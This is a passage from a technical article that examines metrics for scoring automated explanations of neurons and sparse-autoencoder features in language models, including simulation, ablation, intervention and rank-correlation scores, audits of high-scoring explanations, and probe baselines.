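Atkinson and Feucht call a different measure, the ablation score, the gold standard of the OpenAI work. It tests whether GPT-2 XL would still behave normally if the simulator's predictions replaced the neuron's real activations. The researchers run the model on a text three times:

- with the neuron's true activations,
- with the simulated activations in their place,
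- with the neuron fixed at its mean activation over all tokens.

Each run gives a probability distribution over the next token at every position. The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) measures how far apart two such distributions are. It is the average of their Kullback–Leibler divergences from the midpoint between them, and it is zero only if they are identical. Averaging over positions and texts gives

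ablation score = 1 − JSD(simulated, true) / JSD(mean, true).

If the simulated activations change the output by an average of 0.002 and the constant mean changes it by 0.010, the score is 1 − 0.002/0.010, or 0.8. A score of 0 means the explanation preserves the model's behaviour only as well as the constant does, and a negative score means it does worse.

The formula has the same form as *R*², but it measures errors in the model's output instead of errors in the activation. If a simulator wrongly predicts a strong activation on "bear", the mistake doesn't lower the score if the neuron has no influence on the model's prediction there. Unlike Pearson correlation, this score also depends on scale, so the researchers have to convert the simulator's 0-to-10 predictions into the neuron's own units before inserting them.

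The ablation score still doesn't test what a neuron does. A simulator that perfectly predicted the activations of the neuron that is active on full stops would score 1 whether the neuron makes a capital letter more likely or counts sentences. The score is also unstable for a neuron with little influence, because the denominator is then close to zero.

Ablation scoring requires extra runs of GPT-2 XL for every neuron and text, while correlation needs only the recorded activations. According to Atkinson and Feucht, the team found correlation a reasonable substitute and used it for most of the work. The team also checked that people preferred the explanations with higher scores, since GPT-4 might have been writing explanations that helped a simulator but made no sense to people.

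*Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (2024) later applied ablation scores to vision models, using a model trained on images and text as the simulator. Existing explanations scored poorly, and the paper's method, which can describe several roles of the same neuron, scored more than three times as high.

### Low scores, and directions that raise them

Most of OpenAI's explanations had low scores. *Neuropsychology and Explainability of AI* (2024) gives the average as 0.15, close to the 0.160 that Chen later found for a sample of 400 neurons. Scores were lower in deeper layers and in larger models. Explanations by human contractors also scored low, though higher than GPT-4's. OpenAI could improve the scores by having GPT-4 think of possible counterexamples and revise its explanation after seeing the neuron's activations on them.

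More than 1,000 neurons had an explanation that scored at least 0.8. OpenAI took such a score to mean that, according to GPT-4, the explanation accounted for most of the neuron's strongest activity. It added that most of these neurons were not very interesting, and that even a high-scoring explanation could fail on unfamiliar kinds of text because it only describes a correlation.

The activations were slightly wrong because OpenAI had run the GPT-2 models with a faster variant of their activation function, according to an August 2023 notice in its documentation, which the open-source software index Ecosyste.ms reproduces. In GPT-2 Small, the median error was 0.009, and one value in a thousand was off by more than 0.17. OpenAI considered the models' behaviour very similar with either function. Errors of this size should have little effect on a correlation that depends mainly on strong activations.

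The team also searched for directions, or weighted sums of the neurons in a layer, that were easier to explain than single neurons. They started with a random direction, and GPT-4 wrote and simulated an explanation for it in the usual way. They then kept the predictions fixed and adjusted the weights to increase the correlation. They repeated both steps with a new explanation for the adjusted direction. Atkinson and Feucht report that the directions in layer 10 reached an average top-and-random score of 0.718, compared with 0.147 for the layer's neurons.

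The mathematics shows what this kind of optimisation does. Let *hᵢ* be the list of all the layer's neuron activations on token *i*, after subtracting their means, and let *w* be the weights. The direction's activation is *w*·*hᵢ*, and its score is

*r* = Σ(*cᵢ* − c̄)(*w*·*hᵢ*) / √[Σ(*cᵢ* − c̄)² · Σ(*w*·*hᵢ*)²].

For fixed predictions *c*, a linear regression that predicts *c* from the neurons gives the weights with the highest *r*. Maximising the score therefore means training a linear probe with the simulator's predictions as labels. A layer of GPT-2 XL has 6,400 neurons, so on 640 tokens the weights could fit almost any predictions perfectly, including those from a nonsensical explanation. A high score after optimisation is informative only on texts that the optimisation did not use.

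The rise from 0.147 to 0.718 suggests that single neurons are a poor choice of unit, since GPT-4's explanations fit other directions in the same layer much better. SAEs are based on the same idea. The higher score doesn't show that GPT-2 XL uses those directions, because the search adjusts the direction until it matches the explanation. The correlation would be just as high if the direction had no effect on the model's output.

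### An audit of 300 high-scoring explanations

In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) randomly sampled 300 of the roughly 1,700 neurons with a score of at least 0.8. They interpreted each explanation as a strict claim that the neuron has a positive activation on every word or phrase that fits the explanation, and on nothing else.

The researchers prepared two sets of sentences for each neuron. To look for false positives, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fit the explanation and write a sentence around each. To look for misses, they searched a large body of text for words that activated the neuron and had GPT-3.5 decide whether each word fit the explanation. They checked the sentences by hand, found that more than 95% were valid, and removed the wrong and ambiguous ones. For explanations about spelling, they used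 a simple program because GPT-3.5 has no direct access to the letters in a token.

The explanations had an average precision of 0.64, recall of 0.50 and F1 of 0.56. As a baseline, the researchers paired explanations with random neurons. They also trained a linear classifier to recognise the concept from one or more neurons, using either random neurons or those whose explanations were most similar in meaning. The table gives the mean F1.

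| Neurons | One, without classifier | One, with classifier | Two | Four | Sixteen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.00 | 0.29 | 0.44 | 0.54 | 0.69 |
| Chosen by explanation | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.73 |

The explanations contain real information, because the same texts paired with random neurons score zero. The advantage shrinks as the classifier gets more neurons, and with sixteen it is only 0.04. Huang and colleagues suggest that by then the classifier already has most of the relevant neurons. Information about a concept may also be spread so widely that almost any sixteen neurons contain a good deal of it. If so, a fitted combination of neurons can match a concept fairly well even if none of them is specific to it, which is another reason to be careful with OpenAI's optimised directions.

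Within the sample, explanations with higher simulation scores did not do better in the audit (the correlation between simulation score and F1 was −0.1). All 300 simulation scores lay between 0.8 and 1, and a correlation over such a narrow range is weak evidence about the other 99% of neurons.

One of the audited explanations was "small or minor changes, issues or improvements". Huang and colleagues wrote pairs of sentences in which they replaced an adjective with its opposite, such as "a minor turning point" and "a major turning point". The neuron's activations were similar for both, so it seems to respond to descriptions of size or importance, whether great or small. The researchers inspected 100 explanations with misses and found at least six that involved opposites. In most of the others, the neuron also responded to a second group of related words that had nothing to do with the explanation.

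The explanation "days of the week" had both kinds of error. Its neuron was also active on names of internet platforms, such as "Google" and "Facebook", when they followed the word "on". The explanation's false positives were days of the week that did not follow "on". Examples such as "on Wednesday" cannot reveal either error.

Some of the errors depend on how one reads the explanation. More than 30% of OpenAI's explanations contain the phrase "related to", which has no clear boundary. Another explanation is "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods", which leaves it unclear whether a question mark should count. Reading an explanation too broadly adds false positives, while reading it too narrowly adds misses. Explanations about the form of words, such as their spelling, leave less room for interpretation, and their precision was 0.78, compared with 0.62 for the rest.

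### How a score of 0.8 can go with these error rates

For a rare feature whose activations are all equally strong, Pearson correlation is close to √(precision × recall). The audit's averages, 0.64 for precision and 0.50 for recall, would then correspond to a score of about 0.57. The simulation scores were all at least 0.8, and several differences between the two tests help explain the gap.

Like the 50-token sample for the pet feature, OpenAI's test contains few opportunities for false positives. Huang and colleagues describe a neuron that is active only on "2000" but is explained as "year 2000 and 2001". If a test uses the two years equally often, the explanation's precision is 0.5. A top-and-random test reveals the mistake only if "2001" occurs in one of the five random texts. If one text in a thousand contains it, the explanation gets a perfect score 99.5% of the time.

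Misses can escape the test because correlation gives so much weight to strong activations. Suppose a simulator predicts 1 for *k* tokens and 0 for the rest, with precision *P*, and the neuron has the value *v* on every correct match. The mean activation on the *k* tokens is *Pv*, so the earlier approximation for a rare feature gives *r* ≈ *Pv*√*k* / √(Σ*aᵢ*²). The correct matches contribute *Pkv*² to the sum of squares. If this is a share *S* of the total, the formula simplifies to

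*r* ≈ √(*P* × *S*).

A recall that weights each token by its squared activation replaces ordinary recall, which counts every active token equally. In a 640-token test, for example, a neuron might have the value 10 on five tokens that fit the explanation and 2 on five that do not. Ordinary recall is then 0.50, but weighted recall is 0.96, because the five strong tokens account for 500 of the total squared activation of 520. If the explanation also matches two inactive tokens, its precision is 0.71 and its correlation is 0.83. An explanation can therefore have error rates not far from those in the audit on OpenAI's own test texts and still score at least 0.8.

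EleutherAI describes simulation scoring as biased toward recall, but the audited explanations did worse on recall than on precision. This is presumably because the score rewards recall of the strongest activations, while the audit counted any activation above zero.

The audit has its own bias because it gives every word on GPT-3.5's list the same weight. A neuron with the explanation "color-related words" was active on "violet" and "pink" but not on "magenta". If a similar neuron responded to 13 of 20 listed colours, its precision in the audit would be 0.65. If those 13 made up 95% of the colour words in ordinary text, its precision there would be 0.95. The higher figure is a better guide to how the neuron behaves on a typical page, and the lower one to how far the explanation can be trusted for unusual words.

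Selection probably inflated the original scores. A score from ten texts is noisy, so picking the top 0.6% of 307,200 explanations favours those whose test texts happened to suit them. *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* (2023) describes a related problem in a comparison of prompts. With GPT-4 as the explainer, OpenAI's original prompt did best on neurons that had previously scored highly with that prompt, but the advantage disappeared on completely random neurons.

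### Swapping activations between prompts

Precision and recall concern only what activates a neuron. Huang and colleagues also used interchange interventions to test whether GPT-2 XL uses a neuron to represent the concept in the neuron's explanation. They ran the model on "The year after 2000 is" and recorded the neuron's activation. Then they ran it on "The year after 2023 is", replacing the neuron's activation with the recorded one. If the neuron represents the year, the model should output 2001 instead of 2024.

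They chose a few broad concepts, including numbers, verbs, locations and time expressions, which covered about 80,000 of OpenAI's explanations. For each concept they designed two tasks that GPT-2 XL could solve without mistakes, such as naming a country's capital or converting miles to kilometres. Each task had 256 pairs of prompts, and they measured the share of pairs for which the swap produced the other prompt's answer.

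Since a single neuron was unlikely to change the answer, the researchers also swapped groups, from the top 1% of a set of neurons up to all of them. They ranked the neurons by the simulation scores of explanations that mentioned the concept, by how strongly each neuron responded to the concept's words in the task and how weakly to other words, or at random.

Swapping neurons chosen by their explanations changed the answers about as often as swapping random ones. Choosing neurons by explanations about numbers worked somewhat better than chance, but far worse than ranking them by their activations on the task's own words. Swapping the top 20% of first-layer neurons in that ranking produced 80% of the effect of swapping the whole layer. No single neuron was enough for any task tested.

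The successful ranking also used only activations. Activations can therefore help find neurons that influence behaviour, at least when measured on the task in question. OpenAI's combination of a short label and a score from ten general texts was not specific enough. Two neurons with the explanation "numerical values" may do quite different things. For instance, one may detect a number while the other helps compare two numbers.

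The failure of interventions on single neurons is weaker evidence against the explanations. A neuron could respond only to years, exactly as explained, while hundreds of other neurons contain the same information. Replacing its activation would then leave the answer unchanged. The explanation would correctly describe the neuron's inputs but be of no use to someone who wants to edit what the model knows about years.

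### Explaining effects instead of inputs

Paulo and colleagues studied this problem in SAE features. They found one in Google's Gemma 2 9B that makes the model produce words associated with reputation. The inputs that activate it have no simple description, and its detection score was only 0.6, compared with 0.5 for guessing. The feature tends to be active where a word about reputation is likely to come next, which happens in many different texts. An explainer that is given the model's output only has to identify those words.

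For such features they proposed intervention scoring. The researchers let the model continue a set of prompts, once normally and once while they change the feature. Another language model, the scorer, then calculates how probable the explanation *z* is after reading each continuation. The score is the average increase:

*S* = average of [log *p*(*z* | text with the intervention) − log *p*(*z* | text without it)].

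If the explanation is "words about reputation" and the changed model keeps writing about fame and honour, the explanation becomes more probable and *S* is positive. A very strong intervention can make the model repeat the same few words, which is easy to explain but reveals little about its normal behaviour. Paulo and colleagues therefore compare interventions of equal strength, measured as the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's normal and changed output distributions.

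The features of a trained SAE scored higher than those of a randomly initialised one, and real explanations scored higher than randomly assigned ones, which suggests that the score measures something real. Across features, intervention scores had a slight negative correlation with fuzzing scores, so researchers who discard every feature with a low fuzzing score will lose some whose effects are easy to explain. The correlation does not show that a good description of a feature's inputs predicts its effects poorly, because the two scores graded different explanations of the same feature, one about its effects and one about its inputs.

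The problem also affects the selection of SAE features. Researchers often select features by how strongly their activations are associated with some behaviour of the model, then steer the model with those features or switch them off. Guo, Li and Chen (2026) proved in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* that such scores generally do not determine an intervention's effect, even with unlimited data of the same kind.

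A small example from their paper shows why. Suppose two internal quantities are always equal in ordinary text, and the model's output depends only on the second. The first is perfectly correlated with the output, and a linear probe that reads it predicts that raising it by 1 will raise the output by 1. But raising the first quantity does not change the output, because the second stays the same. Ordinary text cannot reveal this, since the two never differ there. A simulation score has even less to do with effects, because it does not involve the model's output.

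Guo and colleagues compared probe predictions with what they call intervention attribution. They calculate it by multiplying the planned change to the model's internal state by the gradient, the rate at which the output changes with small changes in that state, and averaging the result over prompts. In four language models, the median attribution was only 2.8 to 4.6% of the size of the probe's coefficient. When the researchers switched off single features, the gradient correctly predicted the direction of the effect in 91 to 97% of cases, compared with 17 to 35% for the probe.

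The probe's result is worse than coin-flipping partly because the researchers counted a prediction of zero as wrong. The probe reads only the last position in the prompt, so it predicts no effect for a feature that is active only on earlier words. The gap also affected feature selection. In every combination of model and task, switching off sets of features selected by attribution changed the output on new prompts more than switching off sets selected by correlation.

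In one example, Gemma 2 9B gave "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 as the completion of "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Switching off the feature that a discovery method ranked first hardly changed this, but switching off the 23rd-ranked feature raised the probability to 0.403. The researchers picked this example after the main analysis because it showed the contrast, so it doesn't show how often such reversals occur.

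Guo and colleagues still consider discovery scores useful for finding candidates, which researchers can then test by intervening. The gradient cannot fully replace the intervention either. It was accurate for small changes and usually had the right sign when the team steered by as much as a feature's highest observed activation, but at five times that amount it was off by more than half in most cases.

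## Anthropic's rank correlation and its reweighted version

In October 2023, five months after OpenAI published its scores, Anthropic changed both the metric and the test texts. Bricken and colleagues had trained SAEs on a one-layer language model and wanted to know whether the features were easier to interpret than the model's 512 neurons. They scored explanations by Spearman correlation, on examples from the whole range of a feature's activations. They also tried to correct the scores for this uneven sampling, but the correction had serious side effects.

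### From the strongest examples to the whole range

They object to top-and-random sampling because, for a sparse feature, nearly all the non-zero values in the test come from the strongest examples. The test then mainly measures whether the simulator can tell large activations from zero. An explanation could be wrong about every weak or moderate activation without lowering its score much.

Bricken and colleagues had noticed the same weakness in their earlier manual work. Many neurons that respond to several unrelated things seem to respond to only one if a person looks just at the strongest examples. So for a new manual comparison, they divided the range between zero and a feature's maximum into 11 equal intervals and sampled from all of them. One author, who did not know which examples came from neurons, rated 412 intervals from 162 features and neurons on a scale up to 14. The median was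 12 for features and 0 for neurons, where 0 meant that he could not form a hypothesis. The stronger intervals fitted the interpretations better than the weaker ones.

In the automated test, Claude 2 wrote an explanation from 49 examples of nine tokens each. In a new conversation, it read the explanation and predicted the activations in 60 other examples, as whole numbers from 0 to 9.

| Source of the examples | For explaining | For scoring |
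|---|---|---|
| Strongest interval | 10 | 6 |
| Twelve other intervals, two examples from each | 24 | 24 |
| Random text | 5 | 10 |
| Strongly activating tokens in other contexts | 10 | 20 |
| Total | 49 | 60 |

The 60 examples give 540 predictions per feature. Bricken and colleagues drew half of the examples from the activation intervals to get a more accurate correlation, although they considered a purely random sample the most principled choice.

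The 20 examples in the fourth row are hard negatives, which are texts that an overly broad explanation would wrongly match. If a feature responds to "the" in writing about machine learning, these examples contain "the" in other kinds of writing. They show that the explanation "the word 'the'" is too broad, even though it would pass a test made only of strong activations and unrelated text.

These hard negatives are less useful for testing "animals" as an explanation of the pet feature. They repeat words that activate the feature, such as "dog" in "hot dog", while the false positives of "animals" are different words, such as "wolf". Such words can appear only in the random examples or by chance elsewhere. The invented text of 100,000 tokens had 100 of them, so 90 random tokens would include at least one only 8.6% of the time.

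Some details of the procedure could make the predictions easier. To save computation, Bricken and colleagues had Claude predict all 60 examples in one reply, though ideally they would have used a separate prompt for each. A model given all the examples together could detect which subjects recur. Each example also shows a selected token with four tokens on either side, so position alone may give a clue to where the activation lies. Chen later measured this shortcut in other pipelines.

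Claude also sometimes failed to mark where its explanation began and ended, so the simulator received its whole chain of reasoning. This happened for 13% of features and 19% of neurons, but did not change the scores significantly.

Features scored clearly higher than neurons, in agreement with the manual ratings, but features from a copy of the network with shuffled weights had an even higher median score. The comparison left out 168 of the dictionary's 4,096 features because they never fired, and another 292 because they fired on fewer than one token in a million and had other unusual properties. It therefore does not cover the rarest features, for which choosing test examples is hardest.

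Bricken and colleagues also tested the explanations against the model's output. Claude received 100 tokens, half random and half from those the feature makes most likely to come next, and judged which ones fitted the explanation. It was right 74% of the time for features and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for guessing. This test does not depend on the firing rate, but it measures whether an explanation fits the feature's effects, not whether it predicts when the feature is active.

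### Why Pearson correlation gave almost the same result

Bricken and colleagues also calculated Pearson correlations to compare with OpenAI's work. The score distributions and conclusions were almost identical to those for Spearman correlation. On ordinary text, the two metrics can give very different scores, as they did for "pets" in the case with strong hamsters (1 for Spearman, 0.58 for Pearson).

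Their sample removes most of the reasons for such a disagreement. Suppose each of the 30 interval examples contains one active token and the rest are zero. The feature is then active on 30 of 540 tokens, or 5.6%, instead of one in a thousand or fewer. Six active tokens have the value 9 and the other 24 are spread evenly over the lower values, so no small group of extreme values can dominate the sum of squares, as in the hamster example. A simulator that marks exactly the 30 active tokens, without predicting their strength, gets a Spearman correlation of almost 1 and a Pearson correlation of 0.88.

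The gap shrinks further if the simulator also predicts which activations are stronger. Rounding to ten levels also shrinks it, because many tiny differences become ties. Without ties among the inactive tokens, even a perfect yes/no explanation could not exceed a Spearman correlation of √(3*p*(1 − *p*)).

The agreement therefore depends partly on the sample, and it is weak evidence that the choice of metric would not matter on ordinary text, where strong activations are rare and weak ones may be common. Two distributions can also look alike even if individual features rank differently in each, so the result does not show that both metrics would pick the same explanation for a given feature.

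### A score of zero for constant predictions

When Claude predicted the same value for every token, usually 0, Bricken and colleagues gave the explanation a score of 0. They attribute a spike at 0 in their results to this rule.

The rule penalizes useless explanations instead of leaving them out of the average, but it can also penalize explanations that are correct but narrow. "Hamsters in laboratory reports" might correctly describe a small part of what activates the pet feature. If none of the 60 examples mentions a laboratory hamster, the simulator predicts 0 throughout, and the explanation gets the same score as one unrelated to the feature.

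A simulator would usually score higher if it guessed a few active tokens. With 30 active tokens among 540, a simulator that marks a single token gets a correlation of 0.18 if it is right and −0.01 if it is wrong. Guessing raises the expected score whenever the chance of being right exceeds 5.6%, the share of active tokens in the sample. On ordinary text, a simulator that was right only 5.6% of the time would produce about 17 false positives for every correct match.

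### Weighting the examples by their frequency

Since half of the examples come from activations that are rare in ordinary text, the raw score describes an unusual collection of text. Bricken and colleagues tried to correct this with what they call importance scoring, which gives each token a weight before calculating the Spearman correlation:

- A token from a random example has weight 1.
- A token from an interval example has a weight equal to the feature's firing rate multiplied by the share of its non-zero activations that fall in that interval.
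- A token from a hard negative has the same weight as one from the strongest interval.

For example, if the feature fires on one token in 1,000 and an interval contains 8% of its activations, the weight is 0.001 × 0.08, or 0.00008. One random token then counts as much as 12,500 tokens from that interval.

Suppose the strongest interval contains 4% of the activations and each of the other twelve contains 8%. The active tokens in the 30 interval examples have a combined weight of 6 × 0.00004 + 24 × 0.00008, or 0.00216. The 90 random tokens together weigh 90, or 99.97% of the total for all 540 tokens. At a firing rate of one in a million, the interval examples would weigh a thousand times less.

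The following table shows how this affects the score. Every active token counts as 1 to keep the arithmetic simple, so the Pearson and Spearman correlations are equal.

| Active tokens among the 90 random ones | Tokens the simulator marks | Unweighted score | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | All 30 active tokens | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| None | All 30, plus one random token | 0.98 | 0.05 |
| None | All 30, plus one token in each hard negative | 0.76 | 0.85 |
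| None | Only the six strongest | 0.44 | 0.33 |
| One | Only the active random token | 0.17 | 0.999 |
| One | All active tokens except the random one | 0.98 | 0.05 |

A single mistake on a random token lowers the score from 1 to 0.05. The mistake has weight 1 and all the correct matches together have weight 0.00216, so the weighted precision is 0.00216/1.00216, or about 0.002, and the correlation is close to the square root of the weighted precision. At a firing rate of one in a million, the score would be 0.001.

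This severity is partly justified, because an explanation that really matched one in 90 inactive tokens would have far more false positives than correct matches for any rare feature. But 90 tokens are too few to estimate how often mistakes happen. As in the reweighted 50-token sample, "animals" would usually score 1 and occasionally close to 0, although its true score is 0.71.

Bricken and colleagues warn that a feature can score well if the simulator almost always predicts zero. A simulator that always predicts zero gets a score of zero under the rule for constant predictions. But a simulator that marks only the six strongest tokens gets 0.33, far more than one that finds all 30 and makes a single mistake on random text. If one of the random tokens is active, a simulator that marks only that token gets a nearly perfect score despite missing every activation from the intervals. The weighting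 therefore favours narrow explanations, which are less likely to produce false positives.

Hard negatives have the opposite problem. Their weight depends on how often the feature is strongly active, not on how often the words occur in other contexts. "The" is far more common outside machine-learning texts than inside them, so mistakes on it should count heavily. Yet in the table, marking a token in every hard negative lowers the score less after weighting than before. The random examples would reveal the error for a word as common as "the", but probably not for a rarer word.

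The weights also don't account for how many examples come from each source. In the usual importance sampling, an input's weight is its probability in the full dataset divided by its probability in the sample, so an interval represented by more examples should get less weight per example. *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) applies this method to human ratings of images. In the table's first four rows, active tokens make up only 0.0024% of the total weight, although the feature is active on 0.1% of ordinary tokens. The proportion is about right only when averaged over many samples, because about one sample in twelve includes an active random token with a weight of 1.

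Weighting active and inactive tokens by their true shares of the text would raise the score after one random mistake from 0.05 to 0.29. The score would be less extreme but would still depend on a single token.

In the experiment, many features had weighted scores very close to zero, while neurons' scores fell relatively less. Bricken and colleagues suggest that this is because neurons are active more often, so random text tests whether their explanations predict both activity and inactivity. On average, 88% of a feature's activations in the random examples were zero, compared with 54% for neurons.

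These percentages are hard to reconcile with the paper's typical firing rates of one in a thousand to one in a million. At such rates, more than 99.9% of the values should be zero, and 90 random tokens should contain less than a tenth of an active token on average, rather than the roughly eleven these percentages imply. A few very active features cannot explain the difference, because the median was also only about 91%. At least one of the figures probably refers to something other than a simple random sample of tokens.

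Bricken and colleagues used the unweighted correlation for their main comparison. Its sample includes enough active tokens to test an explanation across the activation range, but it makes the feature look far more common than it is, so a false positive on random text barely lowers the score. Weighting corrects the feature's frequency by giving those active tokens almost no weight. It cannot add the missing information about false positives.

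### Later tests across the activation range

Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2024) also used texts with a range of activation strengths, but returned to Pearson correlation. In *Jumping Ahead*, they used the language model Gemini Flash to explain and simulate 1,000 features from each of 154 SAEs. Every test text activated the feature to some degree. Gemini had written the explanation from these same texts, though it could not see the true activations while simulating. Such a test can show whether an explanation picks out the right tokens within a relevant text, but not how often it matches texts in which the feature is inactive or whether it works on new texts.

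Anthropic tried a different approach in its August 2024 *Circuits Updates*, a contrastive test based on pairs of sentences that are as similar as possible, except that only one involves a given concept. When a feature is active on just one sentence of a pair, Claude sees examples of the feature's activations and predicts which sentence activates it. Random guessing is right 50% of the time, however rare the feature is. Since Claude works directly from the examples, the test measures how predictable the feature is rather than how good a written explanation is.

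The team calculated both plain accuracy and accuracy weighted by each sentence's activation strength, measured as a fraction of the feature's maximum. If Claude is right about a sentence with a strength of 0.9 and wrong about two at 0.1, the plain accuracy is 33% and the weighted accuracy is 82%. Unlike importance scoring, which favours whatever is common, this weighting favours strong activations.

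In a second test, Claude sees examples for two features and decides which one a new text is more likely to activate. The team chose among possible metrics by checking which ones improved as the SAEs' loss, which combines error and a sparsity penalty, fell. This check is reasonable only if lower loss means more interpretable features, as the team believed from earlier experiments.

Paulo and colleagues instead reported accuracy separately for different activation strengths. They tested each explanation on 100 texts that did not activate the feature and 100 that did, with ten drawn from each decile of its activations. The deciles contain equal numbers of activations, while Anthropic's intervals cover equal ranges of values, so if most activations are weak, most deciles will consist of weak ones.

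Explanations written from the strongest examples were better at rejecting inactive texts, but their accuracy fell more steeply on weaker activations. A single correlation would have combined these two effects, and a test on only the strongest activations would have missed the decline.

Reporting separate results also avoids choosing one set of weights, but it still requires many inactive texts. Paulo and colleagues estimate that fewer than 0.01% of texts activate a typical feature. An explanation that wrongly matches 1% of inactive texts would make an average of one mistake on their 100 inactive texts, but nearly all its matches in ordinary text would be false positives.

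## Hand-written detectors and probes compared with single features

A few explanations are precise enough to write as computer programs. Besides simulating features with Claude, Bricken and colleagues wrote detectors for Arabic script, Hebrew script, DNA sequences and base64, a way of writing data as a string of letters, digits and two symbols. Each detector replaces the simulator, so the score doesn't depend on a language model's guesses. The detectors' Pearson correlations with the matching SAE features were 0.80 for DNA, 0.74 for Arabic, 0.55 for Hebrew and 0.38 for base64. The team had picked these features because they were easy to analyse, and considered all four explanations essentially right.

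### Detectors built from likelihood ratios

Each detector calculates

log [*P*(*s* | context) / *P*(*s*)]

for a string *s* that ends at the current token. The numerator is the probability of the string in the kind of text in question. The denominator is its probability in the dataset as a whole, which the researchers estimated by multiplying the frequencies of its tokens. A feature's activation can depend on earlier tokens, so the detector tries strings of several lengths and keeps the highest ratio.

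For base64, each of the 64 permitted characters has a probability of 1/64 and any other character 10⁻¹⁰. Suppose "dog" makes up one in 20,000 tokens in the dataset. Its base64 probability is (1/64)³, or about one in 262,000. The natural logarithm of the base64 probability divided by the dataset probability is −2.6, so "dog" does not look like base64. The string "9F3A07BC" has a base64 probability of 3.6 × 10⁻¹⁵. If it consists of four tokens that are each as common as "dog", its dataset probability is 6.3 × 10⁻¹⁸, and the logarithm is 6.3.

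The DNA detector works the same way, with a probability of 1/4 for each of A, T, C and G. It always considers at least two tokens, because a single token such as "CAT" can also be an ordinary word. The Arabic and Hebrew detectors check whether all the characters in the string belong to the script's Unicode blocks. For Arabic and DNA, the researchers converted the ratio to a yes or no based on its sign before calculating the correlation.

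### Why the correlations differ

The last column of the table gives each feature's correlation with the most similar feature in a second network, which the team trained from a different random starting point.

| Detector | *r* with the feature | Where detector and feature disagree | *r* with the second network's feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| DNA | 0.80 | The detector misses sequences that contain spaces or punctuation, and the feature can start a few tokens late | 0.92 |
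| Arabic | 0.74 | The feature is off for the prefix "al-" and for the first token of a split character, where other features are active | 0.91 |
| Hebrew | 0.55 | Another feature is active on the first token of many split characters, and the detector leaves out spaces and punctuation in Hebrew text | 0.92 |
| Base64 | 0.38 | The detector also marks hexadecimal strings, which have a feature of their own, and two more features are active on parts of base64 strings | 0.85 |

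The base64 feature reappears in the second network with a correlation of 0.85, so random noise in the feature can't explain its correlation of only 0.38 with the detector. Bricken and colleagues attribute the low figure mainly to the detector being too broad. The detector also matches hexadecimal strings such as "9F3A07BC", which use only the digits and the letters A to F, all of which base64 permits.

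The DNA detector has the opposite fault. In all but two of the disagreements the team displayed, the feature responded to DNA that the detector missed, such as "TGG AGT", which contains a space. The explanation "DNA sequences" is therefore better than its score suggests, because the program implements it poorly.

The Arabic case is harder to read. Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature is active. The share rises from 25% where the feature is barely active to 98% where its activation exceeds 5. False alarms at such low strengths hardly affect a Pearson correlation, so most of the gap between 0.74 and 1 must come from elsewhere. For a rare feature and a yes/no detector, the earlier approximation extends to

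*r*² ≈ *P* × *S* / (1 + κ²),

where *P* is again the precision, *S* the recall weighted by squared activation, and κ the relative spread of the active values, here on marked tokens only. With *S* close to 1, a correlation of 0.74 could mean that the feature is off for 45% of Arabic tokens and equally strong on the rest. It could also mean that the feature never misses one but varies in strength, with a κ of 0.9. The examples of "al-" and split characters show that it does miss some, but the correlation doesn't reveal how many.

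### Three causes of the same correlation

A correlation of 0.38 can arise in different ways. In each invented case below, the feature is either on or off, and the text is long enough that all the counts are small relative to its length.

| Cause | Tokens marked | Tokens active | Both | *r* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty detector: 594 of the marked tokens are hexadecimal, not base64 | 694 | 100 | 100 | 0.38 |
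| Split concept: all marked tokens are base64, but other features are active on 594 of them | 694 | 100 | 100 | 0.38 |
| Wrong explanation: the feature responds to web addresses, some of which contain base64 | 263 | 263 | 100 | 0.38 |

Precision and recall would identify the wrong explanation here, because both are 0.38 for it, while the other two cases have a precision of 0.14 and a recall of 1. But no metric can separate the faulty detector from the split concept, because their lists are identical. Telling them apart requires reading the 594 tokens and checking which other features are active on them.

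The real base64 feature has both problems. In a dictionary of 512 features, Bricken and colleagues found a single feature that seemed to be active on every token of a base64 string. In the dictionary of 4,096 features, it split into three: one mostly for letters, one mostly for digits, and one for strings that encode ordinary text. The researchers discovered the third only by decoding the strings. Using the detector to compare the dictionaries could give the larger one a lower score because it makes a finer distinction.

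### Labelled examples and sparse probes

Most concepts can't be detected by a simple rule about characters, so researchers label examples instead. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) probed seven language models for over 100 properties, such as whether a text is in French or a verb is passive. They used sparse probes, which are linear classifiers that use at most *k* neurons. With *k* = 1, the method finds the neuron that best predicts the label.

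Gurnee and colleagues compared neurons by F1, and got largely the same results with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is Pearson correlation for yes/no variables. They then used precision and recall as clues to how a neuron's activity failed to match a property. They treat the neuron as a detector of the property, so low precision means that the neuron is also active on other things. One neuron responded to every passive verb but also to neighbouring prepositions. Another was active on most verbs but not on passive ones, which gave it high precision and low recall for "verb".

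These values depend on the negative examples. If a dataset contrasts politicians' names with random words, a neuron for people in general will look like a neuron for politicians. If the dataset contains only names, a neuron for all political content will look like one for politicians. Gurnee and colleagues found a neuron with an F1 above 0.95 for the titles of research papers, measured against random tokens. In running text, less than half of its activations were on such titles, and the rest were on section titles. Even if the neuron never missed a paper's title, its F1 on running text would be below 0.67.

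### Subtracting the score on meaningless labels

A probe with many adjustable weights can succeed by learning the task itself rather than by revealing what the network represents. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) measured this by assigning each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. A probe can learn these labels only by memorising them word by word. They defined selectivity as the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on this control task.

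A linear probe trained on the internal states of ELMo, an early language model, predicted real part-of-speech labels with 97.2% accuracy and randomly assigned labels with 71.2% accuracy. The difference, called selectivity, was 26.0 points. A small neural network reached 97.3% and 92.8%, so its selectivity was only 4.5. Accuracy and selectivity also ranked ELMo's layers differently. The first layer had slightly higher accuracy than the second (97.2% against 96.6%) but lower selectivity (26.0 against 31.4), perhaps because words are easier to identify from the first layer.

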